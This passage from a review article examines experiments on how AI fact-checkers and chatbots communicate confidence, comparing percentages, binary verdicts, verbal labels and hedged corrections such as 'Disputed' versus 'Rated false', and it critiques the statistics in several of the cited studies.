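People found the percentage more informative and were keener to use the tool again, but the advantage was small. Testing six outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the displays had identical effects, there would be a 26% probability of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides .05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about .008, and neither result would pass. It is a bit too strict here because the tests aren't independent, since someone who likes an assistant will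 tend to rate it highly on everything. All five ratings were higher with the percentage, which looks more like a mild general preference than a specific benefit for informativeness.

The difference in trust was nearly as large as the difference in intention to use, though only the latter was significant. The published statistics imply that the average trust rating was about 0.3 points higher with the percentage, on a seven-point scale. An ordinary t-test on that difference would give a p-value of about .03, but the researchers used a rank-based test because the data were not normally distributed, and it gave .062. This result does not show that percentages have no effect on trust.

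A non-significant result does not show that two displays work equally well, so Tang and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. None of the tests on trust, usefulness, competence and opinion change could rule out a difference large enough to matter.

For opinion change, however, the test could not have confirmed equivalence even if the group averages had been identical. The researchers planned to ignore differences smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, but their published t-statistics fit a margin of 0.3 *points* on the rating scale. Opinion changes had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so that margin was too narrow for this number of participants. For example, average opinion change was almost exactly the same for the two kinds of explanation, but the equivalence test still returned a p-value of .146.

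People who saw a binary verdict moved about 0.2 points further towards it than people who saw a percentage, as calculated from the same statistics (95% confidence interval: about 0.4 points less to 0.7 points more). This whole interval lies within the intended margin of 0.3 standard deviations, or about one point on the 20-point scale. The data therefore support a firmer conclusion than the researchers drew, namely that the choice of display probably changed the average shift in belief by less than one point in this experiment.

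### Did the percentage make opinions more nuanced?

In their abstract, Tang and colleagues write that fine-grained indicators "enhance nuanced opinions", awareness of information, and the intention to use such systems. The last two claims match the ratings that showed significant results, but the first is less clearly supported by the results. If percentages made opinions more nuanced, a reader who saw "65%" should finish nearer the middle of the scale than one who saw "true". The researchers report how far people moved, but not where the two groups finished or how widely their final ratings were spread.

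The researchers tested whether the size of the percentage mattered. For each group of posts, they ran a regression that predicted a person's opinion change from the percentage and the first rating. The standardised coefficient, beta, is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. On true posts, higher percentages were associated with larger shifts towards "true" (beta = .156, p = .006). On false posts, the percentage made no detectable difference (beta = .024, p = .663). The first rating was a much stronger predictor in both cases, with an absolute beta of nearly .4.

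Taken at face value, the result for true posts means that a 95% verdict moved people's belief about 1.4 points further than a 60% verdict did. Someone who adopted the tool's probability as their own would rate a 60% post at +2 on the belief scale and a 95% post at +9, a difference of seven points. So people responded to the probability, but rather weakly.

Tang and colleagues' description of these regressions doesn't match the degrees of freedom they report. They say the regressions cover the people who saw a percentage, which should be about half the sample. But they report 255 residual degrees of freedom for the true posts and 276 for the false ones. A regression with two predictors uses up three, so these figures correspond to 258 and 279 people, who add up to all 537 participants.

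The researchers don't explain this, and how to interpret the result depends on the reason. The survey software may have drawn a random percentage for everyone but displayed it to only half of them. People who never saw the number would then have diluted the result, and the number's real effect on true posts could be about twice as large. The null result for false posts would also be less informative. Or the researchers may have coded "true" as 100% and "false" as 0%. The coefficient would then partly reflect a flat "true" moving people more than a percentage did. The figures could also be a reporting error. Rerunning the regressions on only the people who saw a percentage would settle this, and the researchers have promised to release their data.

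### Why would the percentage matter only on true posts?

Tang and colleagues think the difference between true and false posts may come from people's experience with binary labels. Someone used to seeing posts marked "false" might read "probably false" as "false". This alone doesn't explain why people wouldn't also read "probably true" as "true", but platforms mostly label posts they consider false, so users may have formed the habit only for "false". The experiment didn't measure such habits, so this remains a guess.

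The posts' initial believability could also explain this result. Suppose a reader starts at +5. On a true post, a 60% verdict corresponds to +2, which gives her a reason to be less sure, and a 95% verdict corresponds to +9, which gives her a reason to be more sure. On a false post, a 40% verdict corresponds to −2 and a 5% verdict to −9, and both contradict her belief. She may drop it because of the contradiction and pay little attention to the percentage. This fits the large number of people who switched sides on false posts. A follow-up could test the explanation with false posts that readers already doubt. If the percentage mattered there, the explanation would be believability rather than the word "false".

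The assistant's explanations may also have reduced the percentage's influence on users. As described, the design did not soften the explanations when the percentage was closer to 50%, so a false post with a 40% score could come with the same criticisms as one with a 5% score. One participant called the assistant's failure to validate the claims "a huge red flag", and said the same about the source's history of false information. On true posts, the assistant could only report that such warning signs were absent, so users may have relied more on the percentage.

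With only three posts of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of a post's truth from the effect of its topic. Most people have heard arguments about eggs and cholesterol, but nobody could already know about Lactobiosealine. Tang and colleagues also admit that their understanding of the scientific consensus may be imperfect.

The researchers tested whether each coefficient differs from zero, but not whether the two differ from each other. A rough comparison of the published figures suggests that they do, though not by a wide margin, and the uncertainty about who was in the regressions applies here too. The researchers recommend that designers use different visual and explanation patterns for "rather true" and "rather false" verdicts. The evidence for this recommendation is limited, because they had not predicted the asymmetry and found it with only six posts.

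### How people read the percentage

Participants also answered open questions about how they had judged the post. About 54% said they relied on prior knowledge or personal experience for their first rating. About 36% used common sense and intuition to judge the assistant's reasoning and found it helpful, while 6.3% were sceptical, often because it gave no evidence they could check.

Scores near the middle confused people. One participant, who had seen a split of 60% true and 40% false, wrote that it was "almost like a 50% 50%" and that 80/20 would have been more influential. This is quite a reasonable response to a probability, since 60/40 is odds of only 1.5 to 1, whereas 80/20 is 4 to 1. Tang and colleagues suggest that a close split could prompt readers to look for more evidence, but it could also make them doubt the tool. The experiment gave participants no way to look for more evidence.

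Some people who saw the binary verdict objected to an "all or nothing" approach and said it made them rely more on what they already knew. One participant in the group that saw a probability wrote that the percentage, which was a random number, "seemed legitimate" and had persuaded them to believe the post.

Participants' comments can't establish the researchers' conclusions that people generally preferred the percentage and that it increased trust. Each person saw only one display, so no one could compare the two, and the difference in trust ratings was not significant in the researchers' own analysis. The comments are more useful as evidence of how people understood the display.

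Participants' comments suggest some confusion about what the percentage meant. One participant, who found the percentage legitimate, described it as an estimate of "how true the article was", which is a degree of truth. The text on the screen gave a probability that the claim was true. Tang and colleagues describe the pie chart as showing the proportion of evidence for and against the post, which is a third quantity, because 60% of the evidence can favour a claim that is almost certainly true. They also switch between these meanings, at one point giving "This post is 77% true" as an example of a fine-grained indicator. A participant who ignored the difference between 60% and 80% may have been insensitive to probability, or may have thought the chart measured something else.

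### Random scores on verdicts that were always right

Across all the posts, the assistant gave the correct answer an average probability of about 77.5%. If those scores had been calibrated, between a fifth and a quarter of the verdicts would have been wrong. But all of them were right by the researchers' own classification, so the simulated tool was badly underconfident.

This gave the binary verdict an accuracy advantage that no real tool would have. The random percentages had an expected Brier score of about 0.06, while the binary verdicts had a perfect score of zero. A reader who saw "60% true" and kept some sensible doubt ended up further from the right answer than one who ignored the number and fully believed the verdict.

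The scores also contained no information about which verdicts were more reliable. A post on gut bacteria might get 62% for one participant and 94% for the next, with the same evidence behind it. Tang and colleagues call their regressions a "trust calibration analysis", but random scores from a tool that never errs can't test calibration. The regressions measure sensitivity, or whether belief changes when the score changes. Random scores are a good way to measure that because they prevent the quality of the post from affecting the result.

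The setting also limits the findings in other ways. Participants saw only one verdict, so they could not learn from experience how far to trust the assistant. They also committed to a rating before they saw the verdict, whereas a label on social media usually appears with the post. Participants whose first rating was near +10 had little room to move further towards "true", which would hide some of the effect of a correct "true" verdict under either display.

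### Reasons from the text or from the account

The explanations differed little in their effects. People found the context-based version less informative (p = .028), presumably because it left out the claim itself. Equivalence tests indicated that any difference in ratings of usefulness, trust and competence was negligible, and average opinion change was practically identical. The tests used a margin of 0.3 points, which was stricter on these scales than the researchers had intended, so their results are more convincing than they look. For intention to use, the equivalence test narrowly missed significance (p = .054).

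This matters for encrypted services such as WhatsApp, where the platform can't read a message but might still know something about the accounts that spread it. A fact-checker there could perhaps explain its verdict from context alone without losing much trust. But the context-based explanation combined several cues. Participants thought a source's credibility and history of spreading misinformation were relevant, but saw little value in likes and shares.

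*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on a similar contrast. In the first, which used posts about COVID-19, people detected misinformation more accurately with content and social explanations that agreed than with either kind alone. When the two explanations conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. The second experiment added political posts and confirmed the benefit of explanations that agree. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the reasons always supported the verdict, so participants never faced the harder case of conflicting information.

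The study also doesn't show whether a percentage works better with one kind of explanation than the other. The researchers had preregistered a comparison of all four groups but dropped it because they considered the interaction outside their research questions. A percentage might help more beside an explanation of the evidence than beside a remark about the account's followers, and the data to check this should already exist.

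### Percentages in earlier and later experiments

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) tested showing percentages to people judging news before Tang and colleagues did. In the first of its two experiments, people judged the accuracy of fake and real political headlines, with warnings under the fake ones. One warning stated that a machine-learning algorithm disputed the story, and another added that the algorithm had "97% Accuracy". Neither significantly improved people's ability to tell fake headlines from real ones.

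The second experiment, with 624 people, added a warning with three bars, each running from 0 to 100%, for the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture. People who saw the bars identified 78.3% of the fake headlines, compared with 70.1% of people who saw no warning, and did about equally well on the real ones. Their sensitivity, a signal-detection measure of how well people tell fake headlines from real ones, was 1.41, compared with 1.20 without a warning (p = .048). Yet people trusted this warning less than one attributed to human fact-checkers, which brought no significant improvement, so trust in a warning is a poor measure of how well it helps people judge claims.

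The bars did not show the probability that a headline was true. The improvement disappeared once the warnings were removed. Warnings appeared only on fake headlines, so readers could do well by treating any warning as proof that a headline was fake. Like the health experiment, this one did not test how readers respond to false alarms.

In 2022, Chien, Yang and Yu presented XFlag, an AI system that detects fake news articles and explains its decisions. Tang and colleagues cite it as evidence that percentage indicators notably increase trust and help people understand a system's decisions. In their own summary, Chien and colleagues emphasise that XFlag helped users understand the system's goals, justify its decisions and predict its uncertainty, with little extra mental effort. They tested several explanations together, so their results can't isolate the effect of a percentage. XFlag also predates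 the current generation of chatbots and is now mainly of historical interest.

No replication of the health experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the closest later studies varied something else. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) varied the tool's stated accuracy instead of the claim's probability. Participants read a false report that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low, followed by an automated correction. Those told that the fact-checker was 67% accurate still believed the report more if it suited their views on gun control. Prior views mattered less when the stated accuracy was 97%. It makes sense to give more weight to a better tool, and the result shows that people can respond to a percentage even when it supports a "false" verdict. But unlike a probability indicator, an overall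 accuracy figure doesn't vary from post to post.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) uses data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, either without help or with AI labels ranging from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation. Nobody saw a plain true/false verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the intermediate labels helped.

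Other studies have included mistakes, which the health experiment did not. In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim and Perrault (2024) gave 527 residents of Singapore true/false labels that were deliberately wrong half the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared confidence labels, percentages and bubbles on both correct and incorrect chatbot answers.

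## Do confidence labels in words work better than percentages?

Designers can show a system's confidence in words instead of numbers, either by printing "high confidence" or "low confidence" under an answer or by having the chatbot express uncertainty in its own wording. One of the largest comparisons of words and numbers is in *When Should I Trust This?*, by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more, all between March and June 2025.

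These studies dealt with a chatbot's confidence in its own answer to a question, such as how to care for a houseplant. None involved fact-checking, where the tool gives a verdict on someone else's claim and a low number means something different. "30% confidence" under a chatbot's answer is a reason to doubt that answer, whereas "30% likely to be true" under a post implies a 70% chance that the post is false. "Low confidence" under a post is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the post is probably false or that the tool's verdict is uncertain.

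People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know, whereas they may already believe a post when they see the verdict on it. So people probably interpret words and percentages in fact-checks the same way they do with chatbots, but the size of the effects may differ.

### Four readings of "85%"

The interviewees, who were between 16 and 29 and used AI at least weekly, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, first with high confidence and then with low. The mock-ups showed confidence in several formats, including words and percentages (85% and 30%). All the interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. Most preferred percentages, which seemed more exact, though some found them vague because nothing explained where they came from. Professional fact-checkers had made the same complaint about their own tools.

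The interviewees disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One young woman assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several interviewees switched between these readings during a single interview.

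Suppose a chatbot gives the dose of a blood-pressure drug with "85%" underneath. Each reading would lead a user to do something different.

| Reading of "85%" | What the user expects | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong | Weighs that risk against the harm of a wrong dose, and probably asks a pharmacist |
| Share of the answer that is right | The answer is mostly sound, with an error somewhere | Keeps the answer and looks for the faulty detail |
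| Fidelity to the source | The answer strays a little from the page it came from | Opens the page to compare the two |
| Proof of checking | The system has verified the dose | Accepts the dose |

Only the first reading fits a calibrated score. A user with the second might look for a small mistake in an answer that is wrong throughout. One of Tang and colleagues' participants misread the pie chart in a similar way. A user with the third could be satisfied with a faithful copy of an unreliable page. The fourth is probably the most dangerous, because the user takes a prompt to check the answer as a reason not to check it.

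Words would prevent some of these mistakes, because "high confidence" doesn't suggest that 15% of the answer is wrong. But users could easily take it to mean that somebody has checked the answer. The woman who assumed this was talking about "very confident" answers rather than a particular percentage.

Some interviewees said they would use confidence to decide how much checking to do themselves. In the survey, however, asking a chatbot about its confidence was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Users may therefore value warnings about low confidence even if they wouldn't think to ask for them.

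One interviewee suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer rather than scoring the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested something similar by attaching uncertainty to single words, to relations within the answer or to the answer as a whole. Users' confidence in their own final answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 with no uncertainty display, 4.09 when the display covered the whole answer and 3.96 when it marked relations. Marking single words made no significant difference. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but no display detectably widened that gap, so the displays that lowered confidence made people more hesitant in general, not specifically about wrong answers.

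### A small advantage for one kind of label

In the *When Should I Trust This?* experiment, each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one, such as advice to water the snake plant daily, although its soil should dry out between waterings.

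The study compared six versions of the display. One had no indicator. Three gave the chatbot's confidence as a plain label ("high" or "low"), as the same words in a more prominent chat bubble, or as a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed source icons, and one of these also added a confident or doubtful sentence to the answer, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

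Before participants knew this, the plain label earned the most trust and the percentage the least. The difference was statistically significant (p = .033) but small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the label would show more trust about 54% of the time. Neither format differed significantly from having no indicator.

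The words may not have been responsible. In the chat bubble, the same words had no significant advantage over percentages, and they left people with a worse overall impression of the chatbot than the plain label did. The plain label also came with a "Learn more" link, which the researchers don't mention when they describe the percentage display. People may have liked the layout or the offer of an explanation.

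Readers may also have attached different numbers to the words. If they took "low confidence" to mean 45% and "high confidence" to mean 90%, they would have had reason to trust the labels more than the figures 30% and 85%. The researchers didn't ask them what numbers they associated with the words.

The result seems to contradict the interviews, in which most people preferred percentages. But the eight interviewees compared several designs side by side, while each participant in the experiment saw only one. People may also want a percentage without trusting the chatbot more because of it. One interviewee wanted a number for a question about a drug because "high confidence" wasn't good enough: "I would want it to be 100%." He might well trust an answer marked 85% less than one marked "high confidence", and still prefer to see the 85%.

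The level of confidence had little effect on people's accuracy ratings. Across the formats, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, on a scale where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". Taken literally, a 30% score means that the answer is probably wrong, but the average rating for low-confidence answers was still closer to "mostly accurate". People also rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones, with the same averages of 3.77 and 3.62.

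The researchers found no significant evidence that the level of confidence mattered more in one format than in another. That test was quite weak, even with so many participants. The published degrees of freedom imply that about 500 people saw each level of each format. With groups that size, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between two formats' effects only if it exceeded 0.2 points, and the average effect itself was only 0.15 points. Percentages could have been twice or half as effective as words at separating strong answers from weak ones without the researchers detecting it.

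### Confidence scores that contained no information

The differences in trust between the six displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Correctness had a large effect, of 1.94 standard deviations. In the groups that saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one. If these gains and losses added up over repeated use, a chatbot would have to be right about 76% of the time for users' trust to hold steady. But each participant saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether trust builds up in this way.

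The display also had no detectable effect on people's intention to use the chatbot, which the researchers measured only at this point. Tang and colleagues found a slightly stronger intention to use a tool that showed percentages, but their participants had received no such feedback when they gave that rating. Such a small preference may not last once users learn how often a tool is right.

Like Tang and colleagues' experiment, this one can't show which format leads to better calibrated trust. The researchers used every combination of high or low confidence and correct or incorrect answers, so an answer marked 85% was no more likely to be right than one marked 30%. If half the answers were wrong, these percentages would have an expected Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for a tool that showed 50% on every answer.

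The best response to such an indicator is to ignore it. Participants gained nothing by trusting the 85% answers more than the 30% answers, and their lower trust in percentages is not evidence of better or worse calibration.

Trust fell further after a high-confidence display (by 0.57 points on average) than after a low-confidence one (by 0.41). The researchers conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be preferable. The interviews support this. When one participant was asked to imagine a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, he said, "I'll be very mad," and added that he would probably not use AI again.

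However, people who saw a high-confidence display generally started with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust would have dropped more even if both groups had ended at the same level. The effect of confidence did depend on whether the answer was correct (p = .025), which gives the researchers' explanation some support. But a tool that always understated its confidence would also be miscalibrated, and its users would needlessly doubt many correct answers.

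Participants trusted medical answers less than answers on other topics, whichever display they saw. The researchers suggest that confidence indicators also had weaker effects on medical questions, but the interaction between topic and confidence level was not significant in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

### How likely is "likely"?

A bigger problem with words is that people disagree about what they mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Several of the literature reviews it draws on found that each person uses such words fairly consistently, but that usage differs a lot between people.

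*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists how people typically interpret probability words. The median for "likely" is 70%, with a spread of about 11 points either way, and the median for "unlikely" is 20%, with a spread of 15. For "highly unlikely", the median is only 5%, but the spread is 17 points. If a fact-checking tool gave the claim about Eastmere library a 22% chance of being true and called it "unlikely", the typical reader would take that to mean about 20%, but many others would think of something like 5% or 35%.

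People still disagree about what probability words mean when the stakes are high. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies in which people assigned numbers to terms for medical risks. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" 10%, but answers varied widely between and within studies.

An obvious remedy is to give the number as well. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of doing this with 924 people. Participants read statements from American intelligence reports, such as that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. American intelligence agencies have an official range for each term; for example, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Participants gave the range they thought the writers had in mind, and the researchers measured its overlap with the official one.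 If a participant answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%. Putting the ranges behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, helped much less. In a pilot, only four of 12 people noticed the box. Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with statements from climate reports, in which people opened a linked table of ranges about one time in eight. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that a conversion table helps only slightly. A fact-checker that prints "unlikely" and explains it on a help page should therefore expect most readers to decide for themselves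 what probability the word means.

Even when the range appeared in brackets and participants could have copied it from the screen, the overlap was well short of 100%. Some readers apparently don't accept that a writer means exactly what the brackets indicate. According to *Words or Numbers?* (2025), a study of managers' communication, verbal probabilities can change people's decisions even when they have translated the words into the intended numbers. It advises managers to communicate uncertainty numerically. So a reader who sees "unlikely (22%)" might understand the figure but still act differently from someone who sees only "22%".

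This research is mostly about the probability of events, and the studies did not test "high confidence" as a label under a chatbot's answer. But readers of such a label also have to guess what number it stands for, and "high" covers a wide range of probabilities if a system has only two levels.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some designers may prefer a binary verdict because they fear any sign of doubt will make the tool look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement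 that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the online experiments, numerical ranges lowered trust in the figures by 0.15 standard deviations and had practically no effect on trust in their source (0.03). Verbal statements lowered both more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the figures and 0.21 for the source. On the BBC website, readers who saw a range around the unemployment rate found the rate less certain but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people. A range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source.

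Numbers did better than words for official statistics, while a word label did better than percentages for chatbots. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things, and they don't support a general rule that either words or numbers produce more trust. "Could be somewhat higher or lower" is less informative than a range because readers have to guess how large the error might be. "High confidence", which half of the label condition presumably saw, is reassuring. A range around an unemployment figure also implies that the figure is roughly right, whereas "30%" under an answer suggests that the answer is wrong.

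Some loss of trust in a figure is also reasonable, since people who had assumed that the unemployment rate was exact learned that it wasn't. Trust in the source hardly fell when the uncertainty was numerical, which is more encouraging for fact-checkers. But readers of the BBC article already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at about 5.3 out of 7, and people may be less forgiving of uncertainty from an unfamiliar AI tool.

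The size of the uncertainty mattered little. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", and found no significant difference in how uncertain the number seemed. This resembles the weak response to 85% and 30% in the chatbot experiment, and to different percentages in the health experiment by Tang and colleagues. People notice doubt more readily than its degree, and they may not notice a very mild hedge at all. When the researchers added only the word "estimated" in another experiment, people found the figure no more uncertain.

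### When the chatbot chooses the words

A chatbot can also express doubt within its answer, often in the first person. *When Should I Trust This?* notes that earlier research found phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both reliance and trust, and that people were very sensitive to the exact wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) illustrates this sensitivity with figures for how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase.

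| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Someone who is 80% confident could truthfully say either "I'm not completely sure" or "I'm pretty sure", yet nobody relied on the first phrase and about half relied on the second. The "maybe" in the doubtful phrases must have contributed to this difference. The figures rise in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between 0% and 52% is too large for that.

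If a phrase has this much influence, the model needs to use it as readers understand it. Current models interpret probability words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers to 11 expressions and compared the answers with norms from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost the same values as people did. They rated most of the other terms somewhat too high. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The human average for "possible" is itself misleading, because people tend to split between those who take the word to mean almost no chance and those who take it to mean about 50%.

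Knowing what "likely" usually means is easier than using it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement from how many of its further answers to the same question contradicted that statement. They then calculated the average confidence for each hedge, such as "I think", and checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new statements with the same hedge.

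Within one set of questions, the prediction was off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. A fact-checker built on such a model might use "likely" for quite different levels of confidence in medical claims and climate claims, and readers couldn't tell. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across sets, at 12 points, but its hedges all corresponded to nearly the same level of confidence, so they did little to separate its strong answers from its weak ones. Both companies have since released newer models.

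Designers could instead convert a model's confidence words into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values people give to 115 expressions and used them to score models' hedges. These scores predicted correct answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o, a much older model, on a set of school maths problems, where the scores did worse than chance. The researchers then gave each expression a new value based on how often the model was right when it used it. A fact-checker could show readers that value, or choose a different word to match it.

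Another option is to train the model to report a number, as in *ConfTuner*. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared models trained to express uncertainty in words with one trained to use numbers, and the numbers reflected the model's own uncertainty slightly more faithfully. The paper suggests that a system could translate the number into words that a particular user would understand the same way. This would deal with readers' disagreement about what "likely" means, but the system would first have to learn how each reader uses the word.

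Words can improve calibration when they match a model's real confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who read a model's standard explanations generally overestimated its accuracy. The researchers then adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. According to the 2025 journal version, this brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy and made them better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Unlike the "85%" and "30%" in the chatbot experiment, the wording varied with the model's own confidence, so it gave readers useful information.

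## Does a graded verdict correct false beliefs less than a flat "false"?

Wording that reflects a model's actual confidence can help readers tell its strong answers from its weak ones. But people also use fact-checkers to correct false beliefs, and expressing doubt could weaken the correction. A neighbour who is sure that Eastmere library has gone for good might read "probably false" and take the "probably" as a reason to keep her belief, whereas a flat "False" might have changed her mind.

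Tang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of binary and graded AI verdicts, and found that a binary verdict moved beliefs hardly any further than a percentage did. Most of the other evidence comes from labels that human fact-checkers and social media platforms put on claims.

### "Disputed" or "Rated false"

In December 2016 Facebook began putting a "Disputed" tag on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, compared this tag with a blunter one in a preregistered experiment in May 2017. All but a control group of the 2,994 American participants saw nine political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, six of them false and three true. For one group, four of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". For another, four carried "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". A third group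 saw no tags. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

| Tag on the false headline | Average accuracy rating | Share of people who called it somewhat or very accurate | Drop in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% | |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% | 0.26 |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% | 0.38 |

"Rated false" lowered the ratings by 0.11 points more than "Disputed" did (p < .01), or roughly 0.12 standard deviations. "Disputed" still had about 70% of the effect of "Rated false". Neither tag made people measurably less willing to share the headlines. Neither detectably changed belief in untagged headlines, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small increase in belief in the false ones.

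Some participants also saw a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. This warning did more damage than a mild verdict on a particular story. It lowered ratings of false headlines by only 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12.

"Disputed" and "Rated false" differ in more than strength. Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may make the platform seem ambivalent about endorsing the fact-check. A reader could also take it to mean that people disagree about the story, which leaves open who is right. In that respect it is closer to an unsure verdict than to "5% likely to be true", which clearly favours one side. Small differences in wording may also affect what people do with a post. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions*, a 2023 literature review, mentions interviews suggesting that users are more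 likely to share a claim labelled "Divided Evidence" than one labelled "Lack of Evidence".

All the headlines with tags were plainly false, so the experiment measured how much hedging weakens a correction when there is no reason to hedge. A designer who replaced "2% likely to be true" with "disputed" would also be hedging needlessly. The experiment is less informative about a tool that hedges only when its evidence is weak.

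A correction's effect may also depend on its source, whatever the wording. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested this with 2,049 Facebook or Twitter users, who each judged four true and four false posts. The false posts had either no warning or one from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Every kind of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI tool's reduced it slightly more than the rest, even though an AI tool lacks the standing of Snopes or PolitiFact. This advantage was clearest among people who distrusted news organisations, and it disappeared among people who trusted them.

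Horne acknowledges that earlier studies disagree about whether it matters who gives a warning, and Seo and colleagues found that people trusted fact-checkers' warnings more than a machine's. Still, the basic effect of a "false" tag seems likely to carry over to AI. It is harder to say whether an AI tool would lose the same share of that effect by hedging, because Horne varied who gave the warning but not how firmly it was given.

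Some evidence suggests that a correction's firmness matters less in conversation, which is how chatbots deliver corrections. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* describes a survey experiment with 2,228 people in which researchers corrected participants who had said they would share a false story. The researchers found minimal evidence that the strength of a correction or the depth of its explanation affected whether people accepted it. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking were more receptive to corrections of any style. But these corrections imitated replies from other users, and readers may expect a more definite answer from a dedicated fact-checking tool.

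### "Disputed" on a claim people already know

Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested the word "disputed" on a much more familiar falsehood. They showed 1,078 Americans four posts in which Donald Trump alleged fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A randomly chosen group saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tags, and the rest saw them without tags.

The tags had no significant overall effect on the 290 Trump voters (p = .42), but their effect depended on political knowledge, measured by questions about basic facts of American politics. Trump voters who knew a lot rated the posts 0.32 standard deviations *more* truthful with the tags than without them. Among Trump voters who had initially been sceptical of the fraud story, the increase was 0.36 standard deviations. Biden voters rejected the claims with or without the tags, and people who had voted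 for a third party or not at all believed them slightly less when they saw the tags.

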